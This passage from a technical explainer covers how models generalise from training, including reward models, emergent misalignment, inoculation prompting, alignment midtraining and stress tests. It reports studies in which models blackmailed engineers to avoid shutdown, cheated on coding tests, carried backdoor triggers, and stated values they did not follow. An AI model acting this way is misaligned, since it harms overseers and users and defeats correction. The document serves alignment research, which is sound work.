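All these methods need someone to specify what the model should ignore. Explanations might reveal this, since a map of the gradients should highlight the parts of an image that the model uses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in images and training networks to use them. In hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every image of a child before puberty. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images changed the prediction to "before puberty" at least 85% of the time.

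When the researchers knew about the tag and examined images that contained it, the explanations usually highlighted it. Explanations of images without the tag showed no clear sign of a problem. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it. Methods that highlight pixels also wrongly marked the tag in networks that did not use it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of the three kinds tested, so the explanations made people somewhat more doubtful but not enough to reject the model. Among participants warned about possible shortcuts, only those using a method that tests for named concepts rejected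 it, with a median of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a common scale for comparing them. Ross and colleagues had suggested a different approach that does not require anyone to spot the shortcut in advance. They train a network, train another with a penalty for using the features the first relied on most, and repeat. An expert can then compare several accurate models that rely on different features. On the digits with grey squares, the second network ignored the squares, but by the last round some networks used them again, so the expert still has to inspect each one.

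### Explanations in words

People can also explain a label in a sentence, for example by pointing out that "his wife" links two names in a news story. Such explanations seem to contain far more information than a label, but *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) notes that on some tasks researchers have collected thousands of them and seen little improvement.

Explanations may improve a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to their meaning. *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) tested this by randomly corrupting the explanations given to a network that identifies how two things mentioned in a text are related. The corruption made no significant difference to how much the explanations helped. The paper concludes that the network benefited mainly from extra text that it could adjust during training, and automatically generated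 text worked about as well as human explanations. Kumar and colleagues had guarded against this possibility in their board game by comparing human descriptions with template descriptions that contained the same facts. Without such a comparison, a rise in accuracy is poor evidence that a model has learned what the expert meant.

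## Shaping how language models generalise from fine-tuning

Language models take in rules and explanations as ordinary text, which gives developers more ways to use human judgements than with an image classifier. After pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text, a model can write like a careful doctor or like a con artist. Fine-tuning is meant to make it write like the doctor. But developers fine-tune on a limited set of conversations, and many kinds of behaviour fit those conversations equally well, so the model's behaviour in other conversations depends on how it generalises.

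### Reward models

The method that became standard in the early 2020s starts with a reward model trained on people's comparisons. Let r(x, y) be its score for reply y to prompt x. For every comparison in which someone preferred A to B, training lowers the loss

−ln [ exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) ],

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to that choice.

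Developers then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability of reply y in the starting model and π(y | x) its probability in the trained one. For each training prompt, the aim is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π₀(y | x) ),

where the average is over replies from the trained model. The second term penalises distance from the starting model, because reward models are unreliable on text unlike the replies that people compared. The best solution is

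π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ),

which has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior.

Suppose 75% of people prefer reply A to reply B, so their scores differ by ln 3, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. With β = 1, the trained model writes A three times as often as B, matching the split among people. With β = 0.25, it writes A 3⁴ = 81 times as often, so B almost disappears even though a quarter of people prefer it. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, uses the same formula to train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

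Under the formula, if two replies have equal rewards, their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. The objective doesn't constrain replies to prompts outside the training set, so those replies depend on how the network generalises.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to prevent their own shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all the data meant to teach good behaviour came from chats, whereas the tests had the model act on its own with software tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the training may have improved only its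 behaviour as Claude.

The reward model had the same gap. Using its scores to select training examples for such dilemmas gave worse results than having another language model discard the examples of misconduct. The researchers believe the reward model was poorly calibrated for these situations.

### Rewards from written criteria

A developer can also turn criteria like HealthBench's into rewards, so that a reply gets a higher reward for each condition it meets. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested how far such rewards generalise. They described fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. A language model generated difficult conversations in twelve fields, such as medicine and law, each with criteria for one trait. These conversations made up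 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. A second model had the same amount of training on standard data alone.

The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and usefulness, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were all about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

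This depended on the criteria. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven under the trait criteria. This is good evidence that judgements about one subject can affect behaviour in others. Still, OpenAI was testing its own method. Scores on different alignment tests also correlate only weakly across its models, at 0.107 on average, so good results on 53 tests are weak evidence of how a model would do on another.

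Other methods work from a written specification instead of separate criteria for each prompt. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a language model revises its replies according to written principles, and a model does some of the comparing of replies that people would otherwise do. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024), the model learns to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before it answers. Both methods convert the specification into example replies or rewards, so they still depend on which prompts the developer chose.

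### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that this also changed the models' behaviour in ways unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. For instance, the models became more inclined to express anti-human views.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced broad misalignment by fine-tuning models on insecure code and on answers that cheat on a task. In both cases, training on control data with very similar examples but no misconduct did not cause broad misalignment. Earlier work had also found that insecure code caused less misalignment when the conversation included an educational reason for it.

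Harmless examples can also cause misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained a model to express odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. A developer reviewing the data for dangerous content would probably have found no reason to remove the examples of odd tastes.

The size of the change varies a good deal. In one experiment from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning that led models to identify as Adolf Hitler also made them give misaligned answers 11% of the time. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice and measured its alignment on scales from 0 to 1. Its score fell by 0.35 on HealthBench, as one would expect, but also by 0.36 on a general test of misalignment and by 0.27 on compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec.

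The same medical training did less damage to a model that had first learned from the trait criteria. Its general misalignment score fell by only 0.08, and its compliance with the Model Spec by 0.16. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning at this stage, so the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general.

Underspecification helps explain emergent misalignment, because the training data fits both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when someone asks for code", and a broad one, "be malicious". The two rules give the same replies in training but very different replies to a question about politics. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution. They found no strong run that fitted the training data as well and was better aligned in general. The inductive bias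 of ordinary fine-tuning apparently favours the broad rule quite consistently.

The same study found that misalignment is uneven across questions, and that the model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. But fitting such a predictor requires scored answers from a model that has already had the harmful training. The predictor may show developers which questions to worry about once they know that a kind of data is dangerous, but it would help less with a data set like the one on musical taste.

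### Inoculation prompting

Correcting training examples that teach unwanted behaviour can be expensive, and developers may want the other things the examples teach. Two groups independently found a remedy that leaves the replies unchanged, which both call inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, fine-tunes as usual, and then uses the model without the instruction.

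In their first test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to reply in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, it learned to reply in Spanish with normal lettering.

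They then applied it to emergent misalignment. The single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, cheating or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, which is useful if a developer wants that skill, but it means that a model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on four other problems. In one, a model learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned the ambiance was favourable and every other review was not. The test data reversed this pattern. An instruction to rate reviews about ambiance more highly, used only in training, recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. The instruction discouraged the shortcut as a penalty would, but nobody had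 to mark the words that the model should ignore.

They also trained a model only on programming answers that cheated to pass the visible test case. With two of four inoculation instructions, the model solved more problems properly after training than before. Presumably, it had learned from these answers how to follow instructions and write valid code.

A small model suggests why this works. Let the strength of the unwanted behaviour be

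a + b·p,

where p is 1 if the prompt contains the instruction and 0 if it does not. At the start a is 0, and b is whatever effect the instruction already has, say 0.9. The training examples show the behaviour at full strength, 1. Without the instruction, a has to rise to 1. With it, the gap is only 0.1, and gradient descent divides this equally between a and b, just as it did between the weights of two identical features. The result is a = 0.05, so the behaviour is almost absent once the instruction is gone. An instruction with a starting effect of only 0.2 would leave a at 0.4.

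The best instructions should therefore be those that already produce the behaviour before training. In four of their five cases, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour before training and how well it worked when used in training. They could not measure a correlation in the fifth because the initial model did not follow any of the instructions.

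Tan and colleagues found further support when they taught a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. Afterwards, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish, but a similar attempt with Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect. The small model also predicts that any added text would halve the unwanted behaviour, which overestimates the effect. A control instruction that resembled the effective one but didn't mention the coding errors failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

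The method is sensitive to wording. To prevent a model from agreeing with wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues told it in training to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Inoculation may also weaken as training goes on, and in two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, it made the model more willing to misbehave on request. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, the model also became worse at learning to write in capital letters, and they could not explain why.

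### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model and ties it to a context. In the small model, b ends at 0.95. A prompt with half the effect of the training instruction (p = 0.5) would therefore bring the behaviour back at a strength of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.53.

Real models do something similar. In the Hitler experiment, training with an instruction to answer as a well-known person from the 20th century reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 2% when the models were tested without any instruction. With some other test instructions the figure rose to 13%, higher than without inoculation. None of the inoculated models identified as Hitler by default, but they did so in 90% of answers when the researchers restored the training instruction. With a different inoculation, even telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless significantly increased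 misaligned answers. Tan and colleagues likewise found that the instruction "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in a model inoculated against insecure code.

A developer who tests a model only under its default settings would miss behaviour that other prompts can restore. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts that best restore the behaviour produce internal activations closest to those produced by the training instruction. This similarity is a better predictor of a prompt's effect than similarity in wording, so developers could use it to look for dangerous prompts that seem harmless.

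Replacing the instruction with something users would never type does not stop related cues from raising misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught a model an invented word to mark unsafe material, and every related cue the researchers tried raised misalignment, although none contained the word. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests further training that teaches the model to answer with the instruction present as it would without it. Developers can do this for an instruction they wrote, but they may not think to do it for a phrase such as "secure code".

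### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the model's internal activations and leaves the training text alone. At each step of its computation, a language model holds a long list of numbers, h. Researchers look for directions in this space that correspond to recognisable concepts, and a person decides which of them the model should not use for the new task. If v is such a direction, with length 1, then during fine-tuning the program replaces h with

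h − (h · v)·v,

which removes the part of h that lies along v. After training, the program stops doing this.

In the two-feature model, the same operation sets x2 to zero during training. The weight w2 then has no effect on the error and never changes, so weights that start at (0, 0) end at (1, 0), as intended. But weights that start at (0, 0.4) end at (1, 0.4), and when x2 returns, the model predicts 1.4 instead of 1 for the input (1, 1). The method can prevent a model from learning to rely on a concept, but it does not remove existing reliance. If the task needs the concept, as with the ink that predicts malignancy, training accuracy will also fall.

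Penalising a model's explanations requires people to mark individual images, whereas here one judgement about a direction covers all the examples. That judgement is harder to make, because someone has to recognise a concept such as malice from the passages of text that activate the direction most strongly, and one direction may mix several concepts.

### Documents that explain a specification

A developer can also try to change the model that fine-tuning starts from. In alignment midtraining, the model trains between pretraining and fine-tuning on documents that describe how it should behave and why, written as articles, reports or stories instead of chats. The developer has to supply a specification, and a language model writes the documents from it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that work earlier that year on Model Spec midtraining,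 a version of this method, showed that such documents can shape what a model learns from later fine-tuning.

To test how robust the effect is, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter that never mentions cost and requires them to give work to the qualified crews that have had the least. Another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments where both policies lead to the same choice, and tested it on assignments where they lead to different ones.

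The fine-tuning examples were deliberately underspecified, and the documents determined how each model generalised. The model given documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model given documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with examples that contradicted the documents, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

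So few examples could do this because no others distinguished the two policies. Similarly, in the two-feature model, a single example in which x1 and x2 differ outweighs any choice of starting weights. The documents acted more like a starting point than a strong prior. With a strong prior, a learner might have dismissed the 164 examples as errors. In practice, a developer would need training data almost free of contradictions, which is hard to get when some of the data come from flawed rewards.

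Asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change. After training on the 2% of contrary examples, it described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before. Some models trained by reinforcement learning quoted the charter in their reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew.

Other results on midtraining conflict. Kutasov and colleagues combined documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's specification for the model, with stories about admirable AIs. This lowered the rate of blackmail in their tests from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not target blackmail. The improvement in alignment survived reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, compared a model trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs behave well with one trained on the same number in which AIs behave badly. After further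 training in reasoning, the two differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. But on realistic tasks with software tools, neither differed significantly from a model trained on no such documents.

Some of the conflict may come from the training that followed. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's reinforcement learning covered mathematics, programming and question answering, and deliberately left out safety. Baines and colleagues used rewards that did not distinguish between the charter and profit. Without visible reasoning, the charter documents made a difference of only 8% after this training, compared with 34% after supervised examples. The documents also differed, as OpenAI's were fictional scenarios about AIs and did not describe a specification. Baines and colleagues ran most of their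 conditions only once, in an invented world. Companies may also have better unpublished methods.

### Reasons and examples

Kutasov and colleagues also compared training examples with and without reasons. They generated dilemmas like those in their tests, in which an AI can achieve a strong goal through sabotage or blackmail, and collected Claude's replies. For the first data set, they kept only the replies in which Claude behaved well. For the second, they added an instruction to think about ethics, honesty and human oversight while replying, then deleted it before training. Claude behaved well in both sets, but in the second it more often explained why. In a third set, the user, not the AI, faced an ethical problem, and Claude gave advice in line with its constitution.

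| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million | about 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word. Comparing the second and third rows is most informative because the situations and visible choices were alike. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the reasons, since the extra instruction may also have changed the tone or care of the replies, and Claude could have learned from that. In the advice data, leaving out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution raised misconduct to 19%, so advice on ethical problems was not enough without high-quality answers.

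The advice set is impressive because it looks so little like the tests. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated assessment than models trained on the dilemmas. However, Anthropic evaluated its own methods, mostly on two of its models, and the researchers do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

Baines and colleagues tested the more ambitious idea that a model can learn a rule from a description. The documents covered all seven clauses of their charter, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. For the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with descriptions. In a second experiment, with an invented version of the Python programming language, compliance with undemonstrated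 rules fell during fine-tuning.

The two studies are compatible. Anthropic added reasons to demonstrations, which helped a great deal, while Baines and colleagues removed the demonstrations and found that explanations were a poor substitute. A developer who can demonstrate the right behaviour in some situations therefore has good grounds for including the reasons. Developers most need reasons to replace examples when nobody can demonstrate the behaviour, but the evidence that reasons can do this is much weaker.

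### When nobody knows what to prevent

Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that inoculation requires developers to know the unwanted behaviour before they train. The description can be quite general. The phrase "malicious, evil" worked even for the data on musical taste, which contained nothing malicious. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on code that was insecure only when the prompt contained a secret trigger. An instruction that the assistant was evil only when it saw "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger without naming it. Instructions that called the assistant evil without mentioning a trigger, or said only that it would have "an unusual behaviour", were much less effective. The developer therefore has to guess roughly what is wrong with the data.

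Inoculating every data set as a precaution seems to do little harm to performance. When Wichers and colleagues applied the method to clean data, they found no significant loss of performance on the tasks, though one of the two models they checked became worse at following instructions. The larger risk is that a general inoculation creates contexts in which misconduct returns, and developers will not know which misconduct to test for if they do not know what the model learned from the data.

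Concept ablation requires a different kind of foresight. A person can inspect the directions that matter in fine-tuning without having seen the finished model misbehave, and may notice one that is irrelevant to a programming task. But the inspection will probably miss an unwanted generalisation, such as a taste for bad recorder music, if it relies on concepts that look innocent.

Developers who use trait rewards or explanatory documents describe what they want, so they do not need a list of failures. These methods are the most promising of the group for unknown problems, and the best evidence for them is the transfer from health conversations to honest programming. They can still fail without warning where later training contradicts the description, or where the description includes a rule that no example demonstrates.

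Developers can detect such failures only with tests that differ from the training data. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to their blackmail test brought its rate of misbehaviour on that test close to zero. But it misbehaved much more often in situations unlike those dilemmas than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

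## Choosing among equally accurate models

Most of the methods described so far change how a model is trained or edit it afterwards. A developer can instead keep the training procedure as it is, train several models with similar held-out performance, test each one against the behavioural requirements and keep those that pass. The requirements only have to be testable, so nobody needs to turn them into a penalty or a restriction on the weights. Because the candidates perform similarly on held-out data, choosing between them by behaviour barely reduces held-out accuracy.

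Many engineers instead average the predictions of several models, which often raises held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if some of the models generalise badly, averaging them all may do worse on a stress test than choosing one carefully. In the two-feature model, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) predicts 0.5 for the input (1, 0), which is wrong if only x1 matters. An engineer can still average the models that pass the stress test.

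Choosing among equally accurate models works best with an explicit test. In the prostate cancer study, clinicians who compared charts from two models picked the constrained one no more often than chance.

### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

D'Amour and colleagues used three types of stress test. One of them, the stratified test, divides ordinary test data by some feature and compares performance across the groups. They ran this test on ten models that classify skin conditions from photographs and differ only in the random starting weights of their fine-tuned layers. For some skin types, accuracy varied more from model to model than overall accuracy did. Accuracy varies more by chance in small groups, so they shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation to expect from chance alone. Chance could easily explain the variation for one skin type with 437 images (p = 0.29),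 but less easily for another with 798 (p = 0.03).

A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as blurred photographs or scans from a new type of camera.

A contrastive test, such as the earlier one that holds x1 fixed and varies x2, compares predictions on matched inputs. It can reveal faults that don't show up in an average. Suppose that changing loan applicants' postcodes turns 50 correct decisions into wrong ones and 50 wrong decisions into correct ones. Accuracy stays the same, so a shifted test detects no fault, but a contrastive test shows that the postcode changed 100 decisions.

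### What changes with the random seed

To find out how much behaviour depends on arbitrary choices, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another image collection. They tested every copy on ordinary images from ImageNet, on distorted versions of those images, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

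| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images barely helped predict which copies would handle the distortions well. The larger network was much more accurate on distorted images, but its copies still varied.

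Another case study examined gender stereotypes in BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 predictors for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. All the predictors did this about equally well, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's.

For the stress test, the researchers had each predictor rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The difference between the two ratings shows whether a predictor associates the profession with women or men. The correlation between this difference and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across predictors. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while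 the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. More accurate predictors did not rely on gender much more or less than the others, so a developer could choose one that relied on it less with little or no loss of accuracy.

Predictors fine-tuned from the same pretrained version tended to be similar, especially on the pronoun task. A developer who downloads one version and varies only the fine-tuning seed may therefore miss the least stereotyped predictors.

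### Why new seeds may not be enough

Selection can only choose among the models that training produces. If the ResNet-50 scores on pixelated images follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 copies should get about 25% right, and the best of 500, which would take ten times as much training, about 27%. Even the best of 500 would still score far below the average BiT copy.

In the two-feature model, gradient descent ends at w1 = 0.5 + (a − b)/2 if the weights start at a and b. Engineers usually start with small random weights. If a and b are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that w1 reaches 1 is less than one in a trillion. The model (1, 0) also fits the data, but a developer who changes only the seed will almost certainly never find it.

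Neural networks tend to rely on whichever pattern is simplest to learn, an inductive bias called simplicity bias. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, demonstrate it with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the four is enough to predict the label, but in each test set only one still predicts it and the others are random. An ordinary network got nearly 100% right when the handwritten digit was the informative picture, and about 50%, or chance, when the house number or the vehicle was. It had learned to use little besides a few pixels of the digit. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related effect in one theoretical model.

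### Training models to use different features

Teney and colleagues train several models together and penalise them for relying on the same features. For each training image, they calculate the gradient of each model's output with respect to the pixels. The penalty for a pair of models is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles.

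In the two-feature model, the gradient is (w1, w2). Two copies of (0.5, 0.5) have identical gradients and get the maximum penalty. The pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) gets no penalty and includes the model the expert wants. But the pair (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3) also fits the data perfectly with no penalty, so the method produces different models but doesn't guarantee that any of them is sensible.

Images have thousands of pixels, which gives models far more ways to differ without being useful. Models can satisfy the gradient penalty by reacting to different isolated pixels, although pixels hardly ever change in isolation in real photographs. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which discourages a model from reacting to changes unlike those in a collection of unlabelled images. On the collages, they took the best model for each of the four test sets and averaged the four accuracies.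 Ordinary training gave 62.5%. Training 1,024 models with only the gradient penalty raised this to 71.9%, while eight models with both penalties reached 76.2%. Training each model further on the parts of the image it used most raised the average to 84.8%, close to the 85.5% of models trained directly on the test conditions.

These figures apply only if someone already knows which model is best for each test set. The unlabelled images also came from both the training and test data, so they contained combinations of pictures that the labelled data lacked.

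The same selection problem arose with images of tissue that might contain tumours. Ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy at a hospital not represented in the training data, while the best of 12 deliberately varied models reached 81.6%. But the best model for this hospital was usually not the best for another new hospital. A developer therefore needs labelled images from the place where the model will be used. When Teney and colleagues held out 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, the models' accuracy on them correlated almost perfectly with their accuracy on the full set.

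### Asking a person about disputed cases

Choosing among equally accurate models can take only a handful of labels if the images to label are chosen well. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method, DivDis, that finds cases on which accurate models disagree and obtains the correct labels for them. In the paper's running example, every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a model could tell them apart by the animal or by the background.

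DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Every head must fit the labelled photographs. The network also receives unlabelled photographs from the setting where it will be used, some of which should break the pattern, such as cows on sand. On these, training penalises the mutual information between the heads' predictions, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. This pushes the predictions towards statistical independence.

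Rewarding disagreement alone would not make the heads use different features, because a head could give the opposite of another head's answer on every unlabelled photograph while using the same features. Suppose that cows and camels each appear equally often on grass and sand in the unlabelled set. Two heads that both use the background always agree, and their mutual information is 1 bit. It is still 1 bit if one of them reverses all its answers. A head that uses the animal and one that uses the background agree half the time, and their mutual information is zero.

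Lee and colleagues then rank the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree, have someone label the most disputed ones, and keep the head that gets the most right. They tested this on pictures of birds. In the training pictures, every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. Each method's score was its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Two independently trained models scored 34.8%. Using labels to choose between the two raised the score only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to ignore the background. DivDis scored 82.4% with 16 labels, and with only four it did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

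DivDis is not always the best choice. In another test, on photographs of celebrities where the shortcut was only partly reliable, it got 55.0% accuracy in the worst group. An older method, JTT, reached 81.1% when the researchers could tune it with labels that identified the groups, but only 40.6% without them. DivDis also needs unlabelled data in which the features do not always occur together. If every unlabelled cow stands on grass, the heads will not disagree on any image that a person could use to choose between them.

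People can also choose between heads by looking at maps of the image regions each one uses. In a small test on pairs of pictures, one such map was enough to identify the intended head. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations did poorly on the task of finding an unknown shortcut in a single model. Choosing between heads is easier because people have specific alternatives to compare.

### One label, with and without errors

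Suppose one head classifies photographs by the animal, another classifies them by the background, and a person considers both equally likely to be right. Labeling a photograph of a cow on grass does not help the person choose between them, because both heads predict "cow". For a cow on sand, the animal head predicts "cow" and the background head predicts "camel". If the person labels it "cow" and never makes mistakes, this one label rules out the background head.

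The choice of which photographs to label matters. If 5% of the unlabelled photographs are disputed, a person who labels 16 at random has a 44% chance of picking no disputed ones, and so learning nothing about which head to keep.

Now suppose that labels are wrong 10% of the time. After one label of "cow", the probability that the animal head is right is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

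If the label on a second disputed photograph also matches the animal head's prediction, the probability rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. If it matches the background head's prediction instead, the probability returns to 50%. A developer who follows the majority of three labels will choose correctly 97.2% of the time, which rises to 99.1% with five labels.

These figures apply when labeling mistakes are independent. An annotator who calls every large animal in a desert a camel will tend to repeat the same mistake, so a label from a different person would help more than another from the same annotator.

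In practice, even the better of two heads is rarely right about every case on which they disagree. If it is right about 60% of them, 16 error-free labels for such cases will identify it only about 79% of the time, with ties broken at random. Labels can also only help choose among the available rules, which may not include the intended one. For example, a head that merely looks for horns could still correctly label a cow on sand as "cow".

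### Later methods and language models

*Agree to Disagree* (2022), which appeared at about the same time as DivDis, also trains models to disagree on data from outside the training distribution. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for a separate set of such data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) iteratively finds features that simplicity bias would otherwise hide, without using task-specific information, and reports success in an extreme case of that bias. It also notes that engineers can mask the background in an image of a cow but have no obvious equivalent for general language modelling, where current practice relies mainly on collecting larger and more varied datasets.

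In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) introduce HyRe, a direct successor to DivDis for the reward models that score language models' replies. They train one reward model with many heads, each of which can represent a different valid interpretation of people's preferences. HyRe then uses Bayes' rule and one to five examples of a user's choices to give more weight to the heads that best predict those choices, rather than selecting a single head.

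For instance, one head might favour short replies and another detailed ones, with equal weights at first. Suppose the user picks a short reply, and the first head had given that choice a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.3. The first head's weight rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%, and after three such choices it reaches 95%. One careless answer shifts the weights but does not eliminate a head.

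HyRe improved the reward model's accuracy by 20% across 32 personalisation tasks, with less than 1% extra computation. It can serve both groups when 60% of people prefer one kind of reply and 40% another, but developers need another way to decide when to refuse what a user prefers. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) finds that whether training should preserve or suppress differences between models depends on how the people who labelled the data disagree.

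### What people expect a model to get right

A stress test assumes that someone knows how the model will be used. Users of a general-purpose language model decide for themselves what to use it for, often after seeing only a few answers. If it answers a hard physics question correctly, they may trust it with simple arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this step from observed answers to expected ones the human generalisation function.

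Their survey measured it with pairs of questions. A participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Most random pairs did not change anyone's estimate, so the researchers trained BERT on the answers collected so far and used it to pick pairs that were more likely to do so. They collected 18,972 judgements.

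They then tested whether a program could predict when people would revise their estimates. On 492 new pairs, each judged by at least eight people, a fine-tuned version of BERT had an AUC of 0.81. A predictor that used only whether the model had answered the other question correctly had an AUC of 0.60. GPT-4 reached 0.64, but it had only ten examples in its prompt, whereas BERT had trained on more than 18,000 judgements. BERT's predictions suggest that people revise their estimates more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one.

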